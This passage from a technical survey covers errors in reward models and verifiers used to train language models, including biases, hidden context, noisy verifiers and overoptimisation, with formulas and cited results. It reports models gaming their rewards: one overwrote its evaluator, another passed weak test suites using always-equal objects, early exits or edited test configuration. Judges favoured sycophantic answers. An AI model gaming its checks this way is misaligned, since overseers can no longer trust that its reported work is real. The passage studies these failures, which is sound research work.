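If p were the first coordinate, an answer represented as (3, 2) would become (0, 2), and the score could no longer depend on that coordinate. This works if the bias lies mostly along one direction and that direction carries little useful information.

| Bias | What Fein and colleagues measured | Effect of removing one or a few directions |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older DeBERTa model favoured long correct answers, while several newer models penalised them | The bias shrank |
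| Confidence | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt | The penalty for doubt shrank in all five models |
| Position | Preferences varied by 2% to 28% with the correct answer's place in a list | The variation shrank significantly in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models endorsed a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases where they otherwise identified the right one | Harmful agreement fell only at the cost of helpful agreement or other trade-offs |
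| Model style | Scores rose or fell with an answer's resemblance to a particular language model's writing | The bias was too entangled with content for a simple fix |

Removing one bias can go too far, and it can also strengthen another bias. The penalty on long answers in newer models appears to be an overcorrection. Their developers selected training data to prevent a preference for length, and some of the models then preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones.

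Agreement is harder to separate from quality. When a user suggests the right answer, a good response agrees, so the direction for agreement also carries information needed to score responses accurately.

Style bias is related to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model family. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work that found slight self-preference in reward models. In their own tests, the correlation between reward and resemblance to a given language model averaged only about 0.1, but for some models it had a magnitude of 0.2 to 0.4, whether positive or negative. This could distort a comparison between models from different families.

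The fixes for length, confidence and position did little harm to average accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. It was 70.1% before the changes and at least 69.3% after. The benefits could also be small. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Hidden context

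A reward model trained on pooled labels can be wrong even when every rater is right by their own standards. Suppose beginners want code with an explanation, experts want only the code, and each group chooses its preferred style 90% of the time. A reward model trained on one group alone would score that group's style 2.2 points higher. If half the raters are beginners and half are experts, the pooled labels split evenly and the model scores both styles the same, which matches neither group. If 70% are beginners, explained code wins 66% of the comparisons and scores 0.66 points higher, which is too small a lead for the beginners and favors the wrong style for the experts.

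The rater's level of experience is hidden context, meaning that it affects the label but isn't part of the reward model's input. If V is how well an answer suits the person who asked, the resulting error is differential, because the reward model overrates the same answer for one group and underrates it for the other.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, created 60 artificial users with known and often opposed preferences. A single shared reward predicted 52% of the users' choices, barely better than guessing, while rewards fitted to each user predicted 91%.

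They then applied the method to two datasets of real preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment, and found that adding a personal term for each user did not reliably improve predictions. When they planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which shows that the method could detect a strong signal. Strong, stable differences between individuals may therefore be rare in these datasets. The result doesn't rule out weaker differences, or preferences that depend more on the situation than on the person. For example, the beginner described earlier may want only the code when she is in a hurry.

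### Why more data is not enough

Collecting more labels reduces random error but does not remove systematic bias. If raters choose a flattering wrong answer over an honest correct one 60% of the time, 100 labels give an estimate of that share with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 labels reduce it to 0.5. The estimate still converges on 60%, so the reward model's scores converge on a 0.41-point lead for the flattering answer. Shapira and colleagues derive a bias towards agreement even for a reward model with unlimited data. Luo and colleagues likewise point out that the share of wrong labels does not shrink as a dataset grows.

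Extra labels help more when they come from a better source. Raters with more time or expertise can catch errors that hurried raters miss, and recording who gave each label reveals some of the hidden context. Collecting several labels for the same pair shows where raters disagree, but not who is right. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a model trained directly on correctness gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

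## Errors in outcome-based rewards

Wen and colleagues could reward correctness directly because they had gold labels for their questions. Developers who train on mathematics or code at scale usually rely on an automatic check, or verifier, and its reward can differ from what they intended in two ways. The verifier may give the wrong result, for example by rejecting 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2. Or its result may be correct, but the outcome it checks isn't what the developer wanted, as when a program passes every test but nobody can maintain it. Making the verifier more accurate reduces the first kind of error but not the second.

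### How often verifiers are wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that compare an answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

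Test suites accept wrong programs more often than they reject correct ones. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, the largest drops in pass rates ranged from 19% to 29%. AI judges also tend to accept wrong answers. On the competition problems in MATH-500, one judge accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of correct ones, while a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones.

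Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found a way to measure some of these errors without a human or a stronger model. The method is to rewrite a reference answer in a mathematically equivalent form, so any verifier that rejects the new version has made a mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewrites. The audit also found a setup that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

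### What constant error rates do to training

The earlier formula for pass-or-fail success rates also works for single answers. Write f for the false positive rate and m for the false negative rate. S averages f for a wrong answer and 1 − m for a correct one, so

E[S given V] = f + (1 − f − m) × V

Training adjusts the model's parameters in a direction called the gradient. Write g(y) for the direction that makes answer y more likely. The expected gradient is the average of S × g(y) over the policy's own answers, and if errors depend only on V, substituting the formula gives

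average of S × g(y) = f × average of g(y) + (1 − f − m) × average of V × g(y)

The average of g(y) is zero because the probabilities of all answers add up to one, so the policy can't make every answer more likely at once. That leaves the gradient from a perfect verifier, multiplied by 1 − f − m. With f at 10% and m at 20%, the gradient keeps the right direction but has 70% of the strength it would have with a perfect verifier. If f and m add up to 100%, the scores carry no information, and above 100% training makes the model worse.

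GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, and errors change that standard deviation too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average normalised scores of correct and wrong answers is (1 − f − m) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's scores. With the same error rates, a question that the model answers correctly half the time keeps about 70% of its signal. One that it answers correctly 5% of the time keeps only about 45%, because false positives add variation to scores that would otherwise nearly all be zero.

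Rad and colleagues conclude that when f + m is below 100%, errors change how fast the model learns but not how well it eventually performs. When they trained a small Qwen model to write Python and randomly flipped some of the rewards, accuracy rose if f + m was below 100% and fell if it was above.

Verifier errors can still slow training a lot. In the paper's equations, taking ten times as many steps late in training cuts the share of wrong answers a hundredfold if the verifier has no false negatives, but only tenfold if it has some. Real training runs end before the model catches up. With f + m at 70%, the model reached 15% to 16% accuracy, compared with 21% without errors.

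The penalty for moving away from the reference policy can make the loss permanent. Like other mean-reverting errors, these errors have the same effect as raising β, here to β / (1 − f − m). Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time and β is 0.2. The optimal policy is correct 97% of the time with a perfect verifier, but only 65% of the time if f + m is 60%, however long training lasts.

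### Experiments with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems from a dataset called MBPP. They randomly selected groups of answers to the same problem and inverted every test result in those groups. At inversion rates up to 20%, the model's average test score late in training was within 1 percentage point of the 89% it reached without errors. It was 2 points lower than that baseline at 30% and much lower at 40% and above. These losses are uncertain because there were only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At 20%, for instance, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

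At the same rate, errors did more harm when they affected individual answers than when they affected whole groups. With 10% of rewards inverted individually, the best score was 86%, compared with 89% when whole groups were inverted and 90% without errors. Inverting a group reverses every comparison between its answers, but most groups are intact, so the correct comparisons outweigh the reversed ones on average. Individual errors put answers in the wrong order within many groups.

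Other experiments show that tolerance of reward errors varies widely between models and training methods. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Lv and colleagues, who inverted the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were inverted. The formula predicts slower learning in both cases. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time, with a penalty on movement and without the usual limit on the size of each update, and found that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

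Some of the evidence that training tolerates reward errors may reflect peculiarities of Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Rewards assigned at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 55% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 4%. Other explanations attribute the gain to the training algorithm or the strength of the model, and researchers have not agreed on the cause.

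### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows f and m, solving the formula for V gives a corrected score:

corrected score = (S − f) / (1 − f − m)

With f at 10% and m at 20%, a pass becomes 1.29 and a failure becomes −0.14. The corrected scores equal V on average, 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, although no single score does. The same adjustment applied to a success rate is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which estimates how common a condition is from an imperfect test. A measured success rate of 52% becomes (0.52 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 60%.

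*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label content that may break the site's rules. Violations are rare, so false positives matter most. If 0.1% of views are of violating content, and the model detects 90% of it but also flags 0.1% of everything else, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate.

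The correction is then sensitive to small errors in f. A developer who estimated f at 0.15% would get a corrected rate of 0.04%, less than half the true rate. When 1 − f − m is small, dividing by it also magnifies random variation.

Developers can apply the correction to training rewards, but in GRPO they have to apply it after normalising the scores. Otherwise, subtracting the group's mean removes the adjustment for f, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the rescaling. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points in one study with real verifiers and up to 6.7 points in another.

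### When errors depend on the form of the answer

A single f and m can't describe a verifier that is easier to fool with some answers than with others. Suppose it passes 80% of correct answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but 90% of wrong answers that include an official-looking calculation. If 1% of wrong answers include one, f is 10.8% overall, barely above the 10% for ordinary wrong answers. But a wrong answer with such a calculation gets an average reward of 0.9, while a correct answer gets 0.8. The correction can't change which answer scores higher, because it rescales every score in the same way.

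The estimated success rate also becomes inaccurate once the policy uses this form more. If half its wrong answers include the calculation, f is 50%. A policy that is right 40% of the time then has a measured success rate of 62%, and correcting that with the old error rates gives an estimate of 74%.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can determine the true answer, and built specific errors into the verifier. Both models solved about 20% of problems before training. The table gives the share they solved afterward.

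| Verifier's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
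| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models could learn to avoid the formula marker, so marking answers wrong for using it did little harm. Even a verifier that marked every correct answer in English wrong only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

The two trigger words had different effects because of the text that came with them. "Certainly" opened an otherwise normal solution, so the models kept much of their arithmetic. To use "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers and found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model wrote the phrase before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases that appeared in worse answers led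 to collapse.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted poorly how much damage its errors would do. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer did more damage than accepting them on both sides, even though it produced fewer errors at the start. The damage also depended on the policy being trained. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" in this task, so the verifier's error involving that word did it no harm.

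These errors were artificial, but real judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock reasoning phrase. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

When an answer key is wrong, the verifier's errors also depend on the answer, because it always rejects the right answer and always accepts one particular wrong answer. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a mathematics dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that models could learn from entirely wrong keys. They found that at least 16% of the "wrong" keys were right. After they removed those keys, a model trained on the rest scored 8% to 10% lower than one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer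 in a box.

A dataset for turning questions into database queries contained human errors. Of 600 examples, 372 needed fixing, and training on the originals gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions. When half of the mathematics answer keys were wrong, methods designed to handle noisy rewards, including one based on known error rates, did about as well as ordinary GRPO.

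A developer can't generally use the training record to find wrong answers that were accepted, because they look the same there as correct ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this and show that a developer using only the record can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. They instead use audits, which separately check whether some answers are correct. In their experiments, even partial auditing reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

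### When the outcome is the wrong one

A verifier that makes no mistakes may still check the wrong thing. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem someone wanted solved. One way to look for such gaps is to ask what would still worry us if a model predicted the recorded outcome perfectly. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends this exercise, called the Oracle Test.

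American health systems used an algorithm to help choose patients for a programme that gave extra care to people with serious medical needs. Medical need is hard to record, so the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in. Cost is easy to check and is usually higher for sicker people, but it also depends on how much care people can get. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, which made them less likely to get the extra care. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the actual costs were unequal.

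Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, re-analysed the case and found that the programme also affected how well cost reflected need. They treated high cost as a test for high need:

| Patients | Low need but high cost (f) | High need but low cost (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37% | 38% |
| Not in the programme | 37% | 39% |
| In the programme | 64% | 13% |

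One likely reason is that doctors watched people in the programme more closely, which raised their costs whatever their needs. Suppose half of a group has high need, and the programme reduces that share to 30%. With these error rates, the share with high costs would rise from 49% to 71%, so a successful programme would look like a failure. Correcting with a single set of error rates for everyone would not help, because joining the programme changes the rates. Guerdan and colleagues therefore use separate error rates for each decision, and reweight the data to account for who received which decision in the past.

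*Ground(less) Truth* gives a wider account of how recorded outcomes mislead, one that includes such cases. It covers models that help people make decisions, but three of the problems it describes have close parallels in training language models.

The most familiar problem is systematic measurement error. For example, a person can have diabetes without being diagnosed. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) considers people without health insurance, who may need worse symptoms than insured people before they are diagnosed. A model trained on diagnoses would then underestimate their risk. It isn't possible to tell by how much from the diagnoses alone, so Mikhaeil and colleagues also use outside research on how common diabetes is.

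Some outcomes are also visible only for certain cases. Courts can see whether a defendant is arrested again only if a judge releases that person before trial. Similarly, a company that rewards a coding model for changes that cause no faults can observe faults only in the changes that reviewers accept. If reviewers block the riskiest changes, the company has little data on them.

Decisions can also alter the outcome, as the health-care programme did. A coding model may be able to do this directly by changing the tests. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a small model, Phi-4-mini, learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

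Researchers often overlook these problems. Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 experiments on how people make decisions with AI. In 66 of them, the experimenters treated the recorded outcome as the one that mattered, assumed that decisions did not affect it, and gave the person and the model the same information.

### A weak test suite and a full one

In programming, developers can measure the gap between the recorded outcome and the intended one by running the same code against a weak test suite and a fuller one. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on 3,200 competition problems, rewarding them for the share of weak tests their programs passed. The weak suite was incomplete, and a program could also cheat it by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting early, or changing the test configuration. The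 full suite provided the gold label and was not used in the reward.

In the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pass rate on the weak suite rose to 86%. The pass rate on the full suite peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs scored at least 80% on the weak suite and less than 10% on the full one.

Beigi and colleagues also tested what the model had learned about the weak test suite. At different points in training, they showed it a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and how a wrong program might pass. Two other AI models graded the replies. The model began to improve at judging correctness around step 27, at predicting test results around step 47, and at explaining how to cheat around step 103. It began cheating frequently only around step 164.

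The model's reasoning about cheating programs changed as well. At step 40, its reasoning described 82% of them as correct solutions. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and the reasoning described 74% as wrong. In one example, the reasoning included a statement that the program didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests anyway.

This knowledge helped predict later behaviour. Some versions of the model cheated less than 5% of the time but scored well on all three questions, and 20 steps later their average cheating rate was 37%.

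When Beigi and colleagues fixed part of the suite by closing two of the three loopholes, the cheating mostly shifted to the third, which accounted for 85% to 91% of what remained. Rewarding the model with the full suite worked much better, cutting the cheating rate from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and eventually to 3%. But the model's answers to the questions showed that it retained knowledge of how to cheat. When the researchers restored the weak suite 80 steps later, frequent cheating resumed after 22 steps, compared with the 164 it took to develop the first time. The experiment measured this knowledge and the model's behaviour, but not whether the model sought reward as a goal.

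The three loopholes were deliberate and easy to use, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary weak tests lead to cheating. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the original MBPP tests let some wrong programs pass, which raised the training reward by about 8 points. But the model did not learn to exploit the weak tests over 800 steps, and its accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

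## How optimising a stand-in changes its error

Even random errors become systematic when a developer selects high-scoring responses. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the top-scoring response has usually benefited from both. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

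### The best of 100 responses

Suppose the quality V of a model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's error e follows the same distribution and is independent of V, so the score S = V + e has variance 2. The expected quality of a response with a given score is then

E[V given S] = Cov(V, S) / Var(S) × S = S/2

The one-half is the attenuation factor from the earlier regression. Quality accounts for half the variance in scores, so on average it accounts for half of a high score.

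Suppose the developer samples 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner scores about 3.55 on average. On average, half of that score, 1.77, is quality and the other half is error, even though the errors average zero across all 100 responses. If the developer could have selected by V itself, the winner's quality would have averaged 2.51.

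Training favours overrated responses in the same way. The exact solution to the training problem multiplies each response's probability by exp(S/β), which raises average quality V and average error e to 1/β each. With β = 0.5, the score rises by four points and quality by two, so half of the apparent improvement is real. Average quality never falls.

### What makes quality fall

A general rule shows when it does fall. Let T be any measurable trait of a response, such as its length. Weakening the penalty slightly, by raising 1/β, makes each response more or less common according to how far its score lies above or below the policy's average. It follows that

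rate of change of average T = Cov(T, S)

where the covariance is over the current policy's responses. Putting V and then e in place of T gives

rate of change of average V = Var(V) + Cov(V, e)

rate of change of average error = Var(e) + Cov(V, e)

If V and e are unrelated, optimising the stand-in raises the average error whenever errors differ between responses, even if that average starts at zero. The earlier result that classical error doesn't bias training applies to errors that average out for each response. Here the errors average out only across responses, so training can favour responses with higher e.

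V falls once Cov(V, e) drops below −Var(V). The policy's worse responses are then so overrated that, on balance, they outscore its better ones. This can begin partway through training, because the covariance depends on which responses the policy currently writes.

Biologists use a similar formula, the Price equation, to describe how traits spread by natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests it on a small simulated policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on a hidden quality, not on the trait being studied. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated, closely following the equation. It couldn't spread if no available response had it.

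### Rare, large errors

Suppose a reward model scores 999 responses in 1,000 exactly right, but adds 20 points to the other for a reason unrelated to quality. This error has a variance of 0.4, compared with 1 in the normal case, so the score's correlation with V is higher, at 0.85 instead of 0.71. The table gives the average quality of the winner under each kind of error.

| Responses sampled | Normal error | Rare 20-point bonus | No error |
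|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.50 | 3.85 |

The reward model with the rare bonus is the better choice for picking from 100 responses but the worse one for 1,000, because a sample of 1,000 usually includes a response with the bonus, and that response gets picked whatever its quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a more extreme case, in which the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as errors get larger. They prove that a policy can then reach any average score while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy as small as one likes.

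For example, if the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, the reference policy produces an error above 1,000 in one of every billion responses. A policy that produces such errors in 1% of its responses raises the average score by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million in one of every 100,000 responses achieves the same gain at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the error were normally distributed with variance 1, raising its average by 10 points would take a divergence of at least 50.

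The penalty in the training objective is β times the divergence, so it barely discourages such a policy. If error and quality are independent, the overrated responses are no better than average, and the policy gains almost nothing in V.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that average V grows without limit as the penalty weakens if V has no upper limit, V and the error are independent, and neither has a heavy tail. To see which case applies in practice, they examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of random strings and model-written responses. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of the models scored very highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13, so it was not worth exploiting. However, they searched only a tiny fraction of possible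 strings.

The assumption that error is independent of quality is the less secure one. In another of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true quality V is normal with variance 1. Responses with V between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and the rest have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet more than 99% of responses that score above 4 are mediocre ones that the reward model overrates. However high the developer sets the score threshold, the average quality of the responses above it stays below 1.

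### Low test error and high regret

The reward model with the rare bonus would do very well on a test set, because its average error is 0.02 points. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in terms of regret, which is how much less V a policy achieves than the best possible policy. They prove that a low enough test error guarantees low regret. But they show that for any fixed level of test error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

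A reward model can have a small average error and still lead a developer to choose a much worse response. Suppose every possible response makes up at least a share q of the test data, and the reward model's average error size is ε. A developer who picks the top-scoring response loses V only if the reward model overrates that response or underrates the best one. These two errors can add up to at most ε/q, because otherwise the average error would be larger than ε. If ε is 0.01 and q is one in 1,000, the loss can be as large as 10 points. To guarantee a loss below one point, the average error must be below 0.001.

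Language models can write far more responses than any test set contains, so q is effectively zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises moving away from the reference policy.

### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as V. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each smaller reward model, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large one.

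V usually rose and then fell while the stand-in's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gain in V = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in V = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

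Independent normal error makes V rise in proportion to d, which can explain the first term but not the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in other reward models, likewise suspect that the errors in Gao's experiments depended on quality.

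Larger reward models and more data gave higher peaks, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The policy ended at an earlier point on the same curve, with no more V for a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the KL penalty may depend on their training settings. Their experiments leave out any gap between the large reward model and what people want, so they measure only part of the error.

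Overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods of this kind, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for V. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent overoptimisation.

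Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how far a developer can optimise with a given amount of data. They use a simplified model in which the quality of responses is normally distributed. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in V grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Allowing K to grow faster than log M risks overoptimisation, so a tenfold increase in comparisons supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

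Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as V and smaller ones as stand-ins. They increased M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest V that selection reached. The square root of log M fitted these peaks well, and much better than M or its square root. For the smallest stand-in, they could not tell from the data whether log M or its square root fitted better. In either case, returns to extra data diminish quickly. They reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a policy, so the result still needs testing in full training runs.

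### The shape of the curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that select among a model's responses without changing the model. As selection becomes stronger, V can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Khalaf and colleagues state that if V is bounded, it can change direction at most once, whatever its relation to the score. The 20-point bonus is a counterexample, and capping V at some large value would not change that. Quality peaks at around 150 samples, falls to 0.9 at 3,000, and then rises again. With 10,000 samples, about ten responses have the bonus, and the best of those ten is selected. Their conclusion does hold for best-of-n sampling if average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases.

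Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, in some cases after corrupting 25% of the labels. They then used each small model to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs V rose and then fell, while in others the small model's scores matched the larger one's so poorly that any selection made the results worse. A developer can avoid the decline by choosing less greedily among the top scorers or sampling fewer responses, but needs some measurements of V to know where the decline begins.

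Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares training, selection and prompt-writing as ways of raising a score. He works through an example with five possible outputs and two faulty scores:

| Output | Initial probability | V | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
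| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average V starts at 0.31. With score A, training raises it to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 at the strongest setting Wahi tried. Best-of-n selection raises it to 0.68, then lowers it to 0.10 as it selects output e more often. Wahi represents prompting as a restricted family of changes that cannot make the system produce only e, and average V ends at 0.60 under prompting. With score B, training and selection lower average V from the start, and prompting lowers it to 0.04.

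The covariance rule predicts the first steps of training. Under the initial probabilities, the covariance between V and the score is 0.10 for A and −0.03 for B. An audit before training would easily catch score B, whose average error is 0.44. Score A's average error is −0.01, because its serious mistakes are on outputs the initial policy rarely produces.

None of the three methods is always the safest. Limiting how far a policy can move protects against faults in rare outputs, as prompting did with score A, but not against faults in common ones. Wahi describes a real system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23% to 80%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

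### When the stand-in leaves something out

In these examples, the damage depends on where the errors happen to lie. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that there is a more general reason to expect it. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, restates their argument and criticises one of its conditions. The argument has five premises:

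1. A list of numerical features describes the state of the world, and V increases with each of them.
2. The stand-in S increases with some of these features and ignores the others.
3. Resources are limited. Every feature costs something, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
4. Each feature has a lowest possible value.
5. Optimisation continues until it approaches a feasible state where S is as high as possible.

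Every feature left out of S therefore ends at its lowest value. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature included in S. That would raise S further, so S would not yet have been at its maximum.

Neth gives an example in which V is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and S is happiness alone. The feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. V is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both 3.32. Maximising S instead gives 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so if the world starts with 3 of each, V falls from 6 to 4.25.

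To show that the loss can be severe in general, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any level of V, the states within the resource limit that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set when the lower limits on the features are ignored. In the example, happiness can never exceed 4.32 however far beauty falls, so if beauty could fall without limit, V would too. Under compactness, optimising S eventually pushes V below any given level, provided that some ignored feature can fall far enough.

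Neth objects that this condition is too weak because the ignored feature may not be able to fall far enough. If the world in the example starts with 2 units of each feature, maximising happiness raises V from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong because it excludes any V with a lower limit, although a stand-in can cause harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

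Neth proposes a different condition, actual balance, which holds when some ignored feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising S must eventually leave V below its starting point. Actual balance is easier to believe for many real goals. For example, a department that rewards only the number of papers may end up with many insignificant ones, and no number of them would make up for the lost significance.

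But assuming actual balance means assuming most of what the argument was meant to show, so the assumption needs a separate defence for each stand-in. The third premise also needs checking for language models, because accuracy and politeness may compete very little in a short answer, though thoroughness and brevity clearly do compete. The conclusion applies only to the end of optimisation, so we can't use it to estimate how soon V begins to fall or whether a training run with a penalty would get that far.

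Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion by considering how much information the stand-in contains. They consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. An agent acting at random is useless but mostly harmless, because causing a disaster takes skill, whereas one that skilfully maximises an arbitrary reward may change the world in ways nobody wants. They give conditions under which avoiding catastrophe would require the reward to contain an impractical amount of information about what people value. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount leads to good outcomes, much as stopping at the peak does in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

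### When the model adapts to the grader

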